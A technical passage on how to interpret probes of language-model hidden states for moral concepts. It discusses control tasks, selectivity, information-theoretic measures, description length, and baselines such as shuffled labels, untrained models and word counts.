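Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. For tags, they compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. For grammatical parents, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by a weighted product of their hidden states. The percentages below are for ELMo's first layer.

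| Probe and settings | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Parents, real | Parents, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
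| Linear or bilinear, hand-picked settings | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, hand-picked settings | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the default MLP probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective, so its extra accuracy could easily come from memorising words. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. In predicting each word's syntactic parent, the MLP is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure is probably present in a form that a bilinear probe can't read, so they did not rule out MLPs.

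Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layer during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It lowered the MLP's selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 4.1, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity more than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang hand-picked. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on tags to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the MLP's selectivity on parents from −0.7 to 6.2. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tags, but it greatly reduced accuracy on parents.

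Constraining a probe until its test accuracy is close to its training accuracy, as people usually do with classifiers, doesn't make it selective. If the probe has memorised a link between a word and a label, that link works just as well on test examples that contain the word.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' mistakes. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in a company name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe mostly got such words right. They suspected that the MLP had itself combined separate signals for plurals and proper nouns. On the ingredients reading of a moral probe, the probe likewise produces the moral judgment itself by combining simpler signals from the model.

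### First layer against second

Earlier work had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe was less selective on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there, and a probe can use it as a shortcut. The MLP probe was also less selective on the first layer when tagging words (4.5 against 8.8). The evidence for parents was mixed, with the bilinear probe slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

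The second layer's higher selectivity on tags comes entirely from its lower control accuracy, since its real accuracy is lower too. A layer can look better on this measure just by making words harder to identify. Hewitt's post says that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

If moral labels depend heavily on particular words, a moral probe may be most accurate at the layer where those words are easiest to detect.

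### Building a control task for moral sentences

Moral datasets label whole scenarios, which rarely repeat. If each scenario got its own random label, nothing the probe memorised in training would help it on new scenarios, and control accuracy would be about 50% for any probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a "selectivity" based on shuffling labels across whole sequences, and its control accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Subtracting this nearly constant value from task accuracy doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise, though shuffled labels have other uses.

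Each random label needs to be assigned to a unit that appears in both the training and the test sentences. The verb is an obvious candidate. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which differ only in the verb. In near-identical scenarios with opposite labels, the random label could go to the word that makes the difference, and in a dataset written from templates it could go to the template. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows this rule in its grammar tasks, where the training and test splits share word types, so memorising helps.

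An invented dataset has 2,000 sentences built on 40 verbs, with 40 training sentences and 10 test sentences for each verb. The random label for "betrayed" is "not wrong", and the one for "thanked" is "wrong".

| Sentence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| She betrayed the woman. | wrong | not wrong |
| She betrayed the kidnappers. | not wrong | not wrong |
| He thanked the nurse. | not wrong | wrong |
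| He thanked the men who beat his brother. | wrong | wrong |

Suppose a linear probe on hidden states of 2,048 numbers gets 94% of the real labels right and 97% of the control labels, so its selectivity is −3 percentage points. The researcher then compresses each hidden state to 10 numbers and trains the probe again. It now gets 91% of the real labels right and 72% of the control labels, for a selectivity of 19 points.

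The first result was almost guaranteed, because a linear probe with 2,048 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 40 verbs. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes did poorly on random tags because a newspaper corpus has many thousands of word types. Low selectivity on a small moral dataset therefore means only that the probe could have memorised the verbs' labels. Testing it on verbs it never trained on would help to show whether it did.

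With forty verbs, half for acts that are usually wrong and half for acts that are not, random labels will also sometimes resemble the real ones by luck. In about one draw in twelve, they will match the verbs' usual labels on at least 26 of the 40 or on at most 14. A match that low is as informative to a probe as one that high. The researcher should average over many draws. Another option is to write the control sentences with made-up verbs, such as "She blicked the woman" and "She daxed the woman", which have no moral associations for the random labels to match. But made-up verbs may be easier or harder to identify than real ones, which could introduce a different distortion.

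A second kind of control tests whether the probe detects anything besides the verb. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a model for this control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control assigns a single random label to all states from the same position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUC was on average 0.284 higher than the second control's, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.263 higher.

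The moral version of a control task would shuffle the real labels among sentences that share a verb. If 45 of the 50 "betrayed" sentences are labeled wrong, 45 would still be labeled wrong after shuffling, but they would be chosen at random. A probe that uses only the verb does equally well on both sets of labels. If the compressed probe gets 91% on the real labels and 85% on the shuffled ones, the 6-point difference comes from the rest of the sentence, such as who was betrayed.

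Few moral probing papers have done any of this. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan chose to set other conditions for their probes to meet rather than rely on control tasks.

### A selective probe may be reading valence

High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe memorised arbitrary labels for verbs, or for whatever the random labels attach to. The probe may still be reading a different property that tracks the moral labels, and if the model represents that property, the control task will not detect the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far for moral labels when it takes high selectivity to show that a probe succeeds "because the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

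The most likely such property is valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or passage is. "Betrayed", "robbed" and "poisoned" are unpleasant words, and they tend to describe wrongs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction in the hidden states mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative, and that the models use it. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone, because the models had stored the sentiment of the preceding words there. So a moral probe that reads only a scenario's final full stop may still find a summary of how unpleasant the scenario was. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found valence in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 for Apertus-8B.

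On the invented dataset, a classifier that uses only valence would have high selectivity. It receives one number for each sentence, and we can suppose that this is enough to get 85% of the real labels right. One number is almost no use for memorising 40 random labels, so its control accuracy would be about 55%. Its selectivity would then be 30 points, against 19 for the probe that also took account of who was betrayed. Selectivity would therefore favour the classifier that captures less about morality.

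Reblitz-Richardson faced the same ambiguity when comparing probes for the six moral themes. The probes pointed in partly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The shared part is therefore more than a general difference between loaded and neutral sentences. But Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not testing whether it is specifically moral or reflects emotional charge in general.

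Probes for ordinary semantic properties also pass the test easily. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), control accuracy was well below real accuracy on all five word-meaning tasks. A moral probe that passes has met a standard that probes for many other features of a text would also meet.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further and questioned whether it means anything to ask if a probe has "learned the task". They proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the text of a scenario, Y its moral label and h(X) the hidden state. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

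I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A model computes its hidden states from a scenario's text alone, so they cannot contain more information about the annotators' labels than the text does. Normally they do not contain less either. If no two texts produce exactly the same hidden state, which is a safe assumption for long lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the text from the hidden state. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the labels as the text does. This would be true even of a model with no grasp of morality, as long as it gave different texts different hidden states.

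The same reasoning removes the usual case for simple probes. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(Y; h(X)) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, which is 1 bit if half the acts are wrong. The better the probe, the closer the limit, so one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, because on this account a good probe is simply one that has learned to extract what is there.

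They also objected that control tasks are unnatural, because the tags are random and never change with context. The ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. They asked why memorising should count against a probe when knowing a language requires so much memorising. The MLP that mistook "Systems" for a plural name was the more accurate probe overall, which they considered a reason to prefer it.

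The point about memorising has less force for moral probes, where it matters a great deal whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. A model that has memorised that betrayal is wrong arguably has a piece of moral knowledge, but a probe that memorised it from the annotators' labels provides no evidence about the model either way. Control tasks are meant to detect memorisation by the probe.

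Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which degrade the representation but keep the labels unchanged. They replaced the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, with fastText vectors, which are the same for each word regardless of context, and measured how many bits of information were lost. The loss was 0.16 bits for English part-of-speech tags, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty, and 0.55 bits for grammatical relations, or 12.2%. BERT carried more information about part-of-speech tags than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

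In the other six languages, the estimated gain was negative. The data-processing inequality rules out a negative true gain, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. So even in their own experiment, the probes' results depended on how hard the information was to extract. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work try to define "ease of extraction" properly.

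### Zhu and Rudzicz on the two kinds of control

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy in information theory's own terms. They split the probe's loss into parts:

cross-entropy of the probe = H(Y) − I(Y; h(X)) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p and is zero for a perfect probe. If H(Y) is 1 bit, a loss of 0.4 bits could mean that the hidden states carry 0.6 bits about the label and the probe extracts all of it, or that they carry 0.9 bits and the probe falls 0.3 bits short. The loss alone can't distinguish these cases, so the quality of the representation and the quality of the probe are separate after all.

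Under this defence, the worry about moral probes loses most of its interest, because "learning the task" now means getting better at extracting information that was already in the hidden state, and therefore in the text, whether or not the model had formed a judgment from it.

Zhu and Rudzicz went on to compare the two kinds of control. Measured in cross-entropy, selectivity differs from the mutual information by

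KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + a constant

where the subscript c marks the control task. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' measure has the same form without the constant. If the probe comes about as close to perfect on the control as on the real task, both errors are small. On this analysis, randomising the labels and randomising the representation should lead researchers to choose the same probes.

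The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's design they aren't, because each label depends on the word and the hidden state encodes the word. If they were independent, no probe could have got 71% of the random tags right. The same problem appeared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose method obtains tags by prompting the model. It got 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper attributes this to control accuracy reflecting the representation as well as the probe. This matters when comparing layers or models, but does little harm when comparing two probes on one layer, since the extra term is the same for both.

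The experiments don't settle the issue either. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 probe settings on English, French and Spanish, and the rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, which show little agreement. They nevertheless report that the criteria "highly agree", arguing that these correlations are about as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the *same* criterion. That is true, but it mostly suggests that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy can reorder the probes as much as switching controls can. A moral probing study that selects its probe by selectivity should report both the accuracy and cross-entropy versions.

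### Usable information

A definition of information that takes effort into account had in fact appeared shortly before Pimentel and colleagues' paper. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains everything the plain text does, because unlimited computation could break the code. To anyone with ordinary means it is useless. They therefore fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

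I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach without seeing X, and the second is the lowest that any member can reach with X. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a language model can do it when it turns a sentence into hidden states.

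Measuring linearly usable information answers the objection that hidden states add nothing to the text. Suppose half the acts in a dataset are wrong, so the uncertainty about each label is 1 bit. The best linear classifier on word counts has a loss of 0.80 bits, and the best one on hidden states has a loss of 0.35. Subtracting each loss from 1 bit gives 0.20 bits of linearly usable information in the word counts and 0.65 in the hidden states. The model's processing has therefore made another 0.45 bits of information about the moral labels available to a linear classifier.

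It is tempting to call those 0.45 bits moral understanding. They could equally be the result of working out who did what to whom, which a linear classifier on word counts can't do. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to take such contributions out one at a time. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the hidden state, and another on the baseline with zeros in the hidden state's place, and subtract:

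performance on [B; h(X)] − performance on [B; 0]

The score then measures only what the hidden state adds to the baseline. Scoring the two separately and subtracting the baseline's score could give a negative result even when the hidden state contains information the baseline lacks.

The method was also used to compare ELMo's layers again. With simple subtraction, the first layer led the second by 0.04 bits on coarse part-of-speech tags (0.20 against 0.16). After conditioning on the word vectors that feed into both layers, the lead fell to 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20). Easy access to word identity therefore accounted for some of the first layer's advantage, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the first layer still scored higher.

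For a moral probe, the natural baseline is valence. Suppose a probe given only a valence score for each scenario has a loss of 0.60 bits, and adding the hidden state lowers the loss to 0.45. The hidden state then contributes 0.15 bits that the valence score doesn't. This number is much more relevant than selectivity, but it depends on the quality of the valence score. A crude rating of individual words will miss the unpleasantness of "He finally gave her what she deserved", and that missed valence will be counted as part of the hidden state's contribution. A researcher could also add the verb's identity to the baseline, or whether the victim consented. If the hidden state still lowers the loss after many such additions, the improvement is harder to attribute to any one ingredient.

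### Description length

Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find that probe. The number of labels matters for moral probes because a probe that needs ten thousand labels learns more from the annotators than one that needs ten. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this number by treating a probe as a way to compress the labels.

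Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of scenarios, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. Alice sends the first block without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is the online codelength:

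L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the point where block i ends, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The sum runs over all blocks after the first.

This invented example has 80 scenarios and two labels. For simplicity, each probe assigns the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real task: probability | Real task: bits | Control task: probability | Control task: bits |
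|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Total | | | about 28 | | about 41 |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so comparing their final accuracies would give a selectivity of zero. The control labels still take 13 more bits to encode, because the control probe had to see most of the verbs before it could predict anything.

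Voita and Titov found the same thing in Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which holds a fixed vector for each word, the probe got 96.3% of the random tags right and only 93.7% of the real ones. The online codelengths were 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

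They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe itself and removes units the probe doesn't need. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each of their last two layers, while those for random tags kept between 137 and 481. The two codes gave very similar results about which labels were easy to learn, so the choice between them may not matter much. The online code is simpler, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

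Measured by codelength, ELMo's first layer did better than its second. The real tags took 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, while random tags took 515 and 717. The difference between random and real tags is larger for the second layer, just as its selectivity was, again because random tags are harder to learn there. Together with the result from conditional probing, this suggests that selectivity is a poor guide to which layer holds more of a property, however useful it may be for choosing a probe.

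A short code for moral labels would mean that the probe needs only a few examples to identify the annotators' distinction, and that the hidden states already encode it simply. That would count against the view that the probe learned its morality from the labels. A long code is harder to interpret. The model may not encode the distinction, it may encode it in a form that is hard for the probe to decode, or the annotators may have applied their own conventions, such as counting imprudence as wrong, that take many examples to learn.

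Valence would also have a short code, because a probe needs very few labels to learn that unpleasant scenarios tend to be wrong. The remedy is to give Alice and Bob the valence scores as well and measure how many bits the hidden states still save. On a dataset with pleasant acts that are wrong, such as flattering a rival into a bad investment, and unpleasant acts that are right, such as setting a child's broken arm, the valence scores would save very few bits.

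## Shuffled labels, untrained models and word-count baselines

A good control task for moral sentences takes some work to build, and most probing papers use simpler baselines. Researchers retrain the probe on shuffled labels, on hidden states from a model with random weights, or on word counts without a language model. Each baseline removes one thing the probe might depend on, and the drop in accuracy shows how much that thing mattered, though researchers often infer more from the drop than that.

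| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between each scenario and its own label | The hidden states, the proportion of each label, the training procedure | That the score comes from uneven labels or a flawed procedure |
| Untrained model | Everything the model learned | The words of the text, in scrambled form | That any network of the same shape would have done as well |
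| Random projection | Most of the probe's adjustable weights | A rough copy of the distances between scenarios | That the score depends on having thousands of weights |
| Word counts | The language model and the order of the words | Which words occur, and how often | That vocabulary alone accounts for the score |

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how easily a linear classifier fits its training data. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

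2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If N is no larger than d + 1, the bracket adds up to 2^(N−1) and the total is 2^N, so a hyperplane can produce every labelling there is.

The probe fits a labelling exactly when w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ for every training scenario i, where tᵢ is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. This gives N equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d weights in w and the bias b. If the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for any labelling whenever N is at most d + 1.

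The hidden states of OLMo-2 1B have 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 2,049 scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson's moral-theme probes had 64 training sentences each, so they could have fitted any of the 2^64 possible labellings. With 4,098 scenarios, a probe can still fit exactly half of all labellings, but with 4,500 it can fit only about one in a billion.

### Why shuffled labels give 50%

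Shuffling randomly reassigns the existing labels among the training scenarios, so if half were labeled "wrong" before, half still are. On a small dataset, the retrained probe can fit the new labels perfectly. Its accuracy on held-out scenarios with their real labels will average 50%.

Swapping "wrong" and "not wrong" throughout a shuffle gives another, equally likely shuffle. As long as the training procedure treats the two labels alike, training on the swapped labels produces the same probe with w and b negated, which gives the opposite answer for every scenario. Over all shuffles, the probe therefore answers "wrong" half of the time for each held-out scenario, so it is right half of the time whatever the scenario's real label.

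Some researchers shuffle the test labels too. Accuracy is still near 50%, because unlike the words in a control task, whole scenarios rarely repeat.

With shuffled labels, accuracy would fall to 50% whether the model had judged every act, the model had only represented the ingredients of a judgment, or the probe had been picking up the mood of the last sentence. The drop is therefore no evidence for the first explanation over the other two. Accuracy would also fall to 50% if word counts replaced the hidden states.

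The 50% figure is an average, and a single shuffle can give a very different accuracy. If the hidden states form two tight clumps, one of wrong acts and one of acceptable acts, a shuffle will by chance leave slightly more "wrong" labels in one clump than in the other. The probe then classifies that whole clump as wrong, and its accuracy on the real test labels is either 100% or 0%. Researchers should run many shuffles and report the spread as well as the average.

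The shuffled-label baseline does catch some common mistakes. If 80% of the acts in a dataset are wrong, a probe trained on shuffled labels learns to answer "wrong" nearly every time and scores about 80%, so a score of 82% with the real labels is unimpressive. The baseline can also reveal that a score is inflated because the best layer was chosen by its test score. With 16 test sentences and 16 layers whose scores were independent, the best layer would average about 72% on meaningless labels. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, also by Reblitz-Richardson, reports that the best layer of OLMo-2 1B, before any training, gave the right answer for 11 of 16 test sentences about authority (69%).

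Leakage from duplicate scenarios is easier to miss. If copies of a scenario appear in both the training and test splits, the probe's score on the real labels goes up, but shuffling row by row gives the copies unrelated labels, so the baseline stays at 50%. The baseline exposes the leak only if all copies of a scenario get the same shuffled label across both splits.

### What researchers conclude from the drop

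The most careful statement comes from a study of blame. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked models how responsible or blameworthy a person was for a bad outcome. They then trained probes for five properties that psychologists think people consider when they assign blame:

- whether the person acted intentionally
- whether they acted freely
- whether they knew or should have known what would happen
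- whether they could have prevented it
- whether they had a duty to

The probes were trained on these ingredients of a moral judgment, not on the verdict itself. In Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, accuracy, with both labels weighted equally, approached 90% for intention and duty. When the training labels were shuffled, it stayed near 50% in all five models. Yu and colleagues take this to mean only that the score depends on which label goes with which hidden state, and not on label balance or the fitting procedure alone.

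*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that its probes are "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation". The probes were trained to predict which of four multiple-choice answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give, using hidden states from partway through its written reasoning. A probe that takes a learned weighted average over many tokens was right 87.98% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels was right 28.24% of the time, which is about chance.

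A drop to chance on random labels doesn't show that the probe performs no extra computation. A probe that worked out the answer for itself from facts in the hidden states should also drop to chance, because random labels follow no rule that it could learn.

Boppana and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere in the paper. They trained the probe on general-knowledge questions and tested it, without further training, on graduate-level science questions, where it still predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer 67.77% of the time. They also cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. On the general-knowledge questions, the model could often give its final answer from the start. The probe had no human conventions to learn because its labels were the model's own answers.

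Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, interpret the same control similarly, but their results include a counterexample. They trained probes to detect four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) in matched pairs of short passages written by GPT-4o. When they randomised either the labels or the input text, accuracy fell to around 50%. They believe this shows that "the probes are not learning the concepts themselves".

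But they also averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to the tokens before its first layer, and a probe on that average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. At that point the model has not combined any words, and each token has the same vector in every sentence. Only the probe combines those vectors into a decision about ambition, and by the mirror-image argument shuffled labels would bring its accuracy down to 50% as well. In one of the pairs, the passage with ambition begins "I aim to reach a million followers" and the one without it begins "I need the followers to see this", so a single word like "aim" may help the probe a lot.

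### Untrained models

A language model with random weights has no knowledge of morality, or of anything else, but its hidden states still depend on the text. Each token has a random vector, and it is the same vector every time the token appears. Write e_v for the vector of word v and c_v for the number of times it occurs among the n words of a scenario. The average over the scenario is

h̄ = (1/n) Σ c_v e_v

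and a linear probe computes

w·h̄ + b = (1/n) Σ c_v (w·e_v) + b

So the probe gives every word a fixed score, w·e_v, and averages the scores, which makes it a word-count classifier. The formula is exact only for the input layer, but transformers add each layer's output to its input, so the word vectors also persist in later layers, though less cleanly.

Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported in 2018 that probes on untrained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, did strikingly well on grammatical tasks. The effect disappeared when they gave the probes less training data. An untrained network preserves information about the words, but a probe needs many labeled examples to use it. After the network is trained, a probe can learn some properties from only a few.

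In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of true and false statements about the classes that animals belong to, and tested them on the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B with its trained weights, all four reached an AUC of 1.0. After they replaced the weights with random ones, the same probes scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50. They conclude that the probes could not have constructed a direction for truth by themselves and that it comes from the model's training.

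This seems right for those statements. No probe could learn from a few hundred labels which animals are mammals unless the hidden states already contained that information. But we shouldn't expect the same contrast on moral data. Recognising words like "mammal" helps little if they occur in both true and false statements. Words like "betrayed" occur mostly in sentences that annotators call wrong, so a random model that preserves them also preserves much of the information needed to predict the label.

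Bao and colleagues also used the hidden state at the final token. In a random network, that vector holds little information about the earlier words, which lowers the baseline further. Averaging over all tokens would give a stronger baseline.

Even with averaging, an untrained model can make a task look harder than it is. In Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probes had to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman". On OLMo-2 1B before training, their accuracy averaged 0.586 over the 16 layers, while word counts alone gave 0.86. The untrained hidden states encoded the same words, but the probe evidently couldn't make much use of them in 50 passes over the data. Compared with only the untrained baseline, the trained model's 0.95 would have looked like a gain of more than 36 points from pretraining.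 Most of that gain could come from pretraining making vocabulary easier for a probe to use.

The untrained-model baseline also doesn't show what the model learned. Pretraining improves how a model represents valence, synonyms, who did what to whom and perhaps right and wrong. The difference in probe accuracy between trained and random weights combines the effects of these improvements, so a researcher can't attribute all of it to the one being probed for.

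### Random projections

Shrinking the probe is another way to limit what it can learn from the labels. Yu and colleagues used a fixed random matrix to compress each hidden state to 64 values, then trained the probe on those. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on 64 values can fit every labelling of 65 points and half the labellings of 130. The dataset had thousands of questions, so the probe could no longer memorise the labels.

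A random projection roughly preserves distances, so two scenarios with very different hidden states usually still differ when each state is reduced to 64 numbers. A projected probe can therefore succeed when the distinction it is trained to detect makes a large difference to the hidden state. It does worse when that difference is small compared with other variation. The full probes generally did better than the projected ones. Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison with projected probes is "a compression comparison, not a label-independent chance baseline", so a projected probe's score of 75% is not evidence of a flaw in the full probe.

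Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed their hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In the fifteenth layer of Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition was 91% accurate with all 4,096 dimensions, 80% with 80 components and 74% with 20. They reason that if such a small probe still works, the concept must be in the hidden states. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a simple property that correlates with the concept, as valence does with moral labels, would survive compression equally well.

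### Word counts

The usual word-count baseline is TF-IDF with logistic regression. Each text becomes a long list with one entry for every word in the dataset, and the entry for a word is

(times it occurs in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing it)

The logarithm reduces the weight of words like "the" that occur in nearly every text. A linear classifier then learns a score for each word. The classifier's accuracy is the lexical floor. If a probe doesn't exceed it, word counts are enough to explain the probe's result. Some versions count short runs of words or letters, called n-grams.

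Reblitz-Richardson's paper reports this floor for moral probes more fully than most. It probes 37 versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps early in training, for four distinctions. All four datasets consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences.

| Distinction | What differs within a pair | Word counts | Probe first averages 0.70 at step | Probe at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | One loaded verb: "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
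| Positive or negative | One adjective: "excellent" or "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral or immoral, in context | A mild word after the same verb: lied to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical or not | Word order or agreement | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

*Probe scores are averages over the model's 16 layers.*

The probes start to work in the same order as their word-count scores. The early success in the first row shows how quickly loaded vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rejected the claim that a language model acquires morality within its first thousand steps.

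The probe still beats word counts by ten points on those pairs, 0.96 against 0.86. A word-count classifier treats "deceived" and "betrayed" as unrelated, and it has no score for a word that never occurred in training. A trained language model gives the two words similar vectors, so a probe that learned from one can classify sentences containing the other. That alone could account for the ten points, even if the model makes no judgment about the woman or what anyone did to her.

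Hendrycks and colleagues had used a stricter baseline in the ETHICS paper. They averaged ready-made word vectors, which place related words close together, and trained a classifier on the averages. It matched 62.9% of the commonsense labels on the ordinary test set and 44.0% on the Hard Test, where guessing gives 50%. The score below chance means that the usual associations between words and labels tend to predict the wrong label on the Hard Test, because the team had selected items that misled two small language models. A probe that relied on the same associations should also do badly there, so its Hard Test score is more useful to report.

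The Moral Stories dataset offers another way to reduce the influence of vocabulary. Emelin and colleagues identified words that occur mainly in moral actions or mainly in immoral actions, and put the stories with the fewest of these words in the test set. In a second split, the test set contains the stories whose moral and immoral actions have the most similar wording. A probe can still learn word cues from the training stories, but they help it much less on the test stories.

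Word-count baselines have already cast doubt on some impressive results outside ethics. Probes that detect harmful requests to a chatbot often have reported accuracies close to 100%, but Cheng Wang and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple n-gram classifiers did about as well. When they rewrote harmful requests to be harmless but kept the structure, the probes failed, and the team traced the probes' decisions to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Moral datasets could be tested the same way, for example by changing "How do I kill my neighbour?" to "How do I kill the weeds on my patio?"

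A low baseline score can also mislead, because it measures only what one kind of classifier can do. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a set of five documents contained the answer to a question, lacked it, or gave two conflicting answers. The best probes reached 91%, while a word-count baseline, TF-IDF, reached 35.6%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy with randomised labels was 33.2%, and the main paper draws no further conclusion from that result. Huq and colleagues made the conflicting sets by adding a copy of the correct document with the answer changed. Two of the five documents are therefore nearly identical, and a program that measured how much the documents overlap would probably identify most conflicts without any language model. TF-IDF misses this overlap because the repeated words are different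 for every question.

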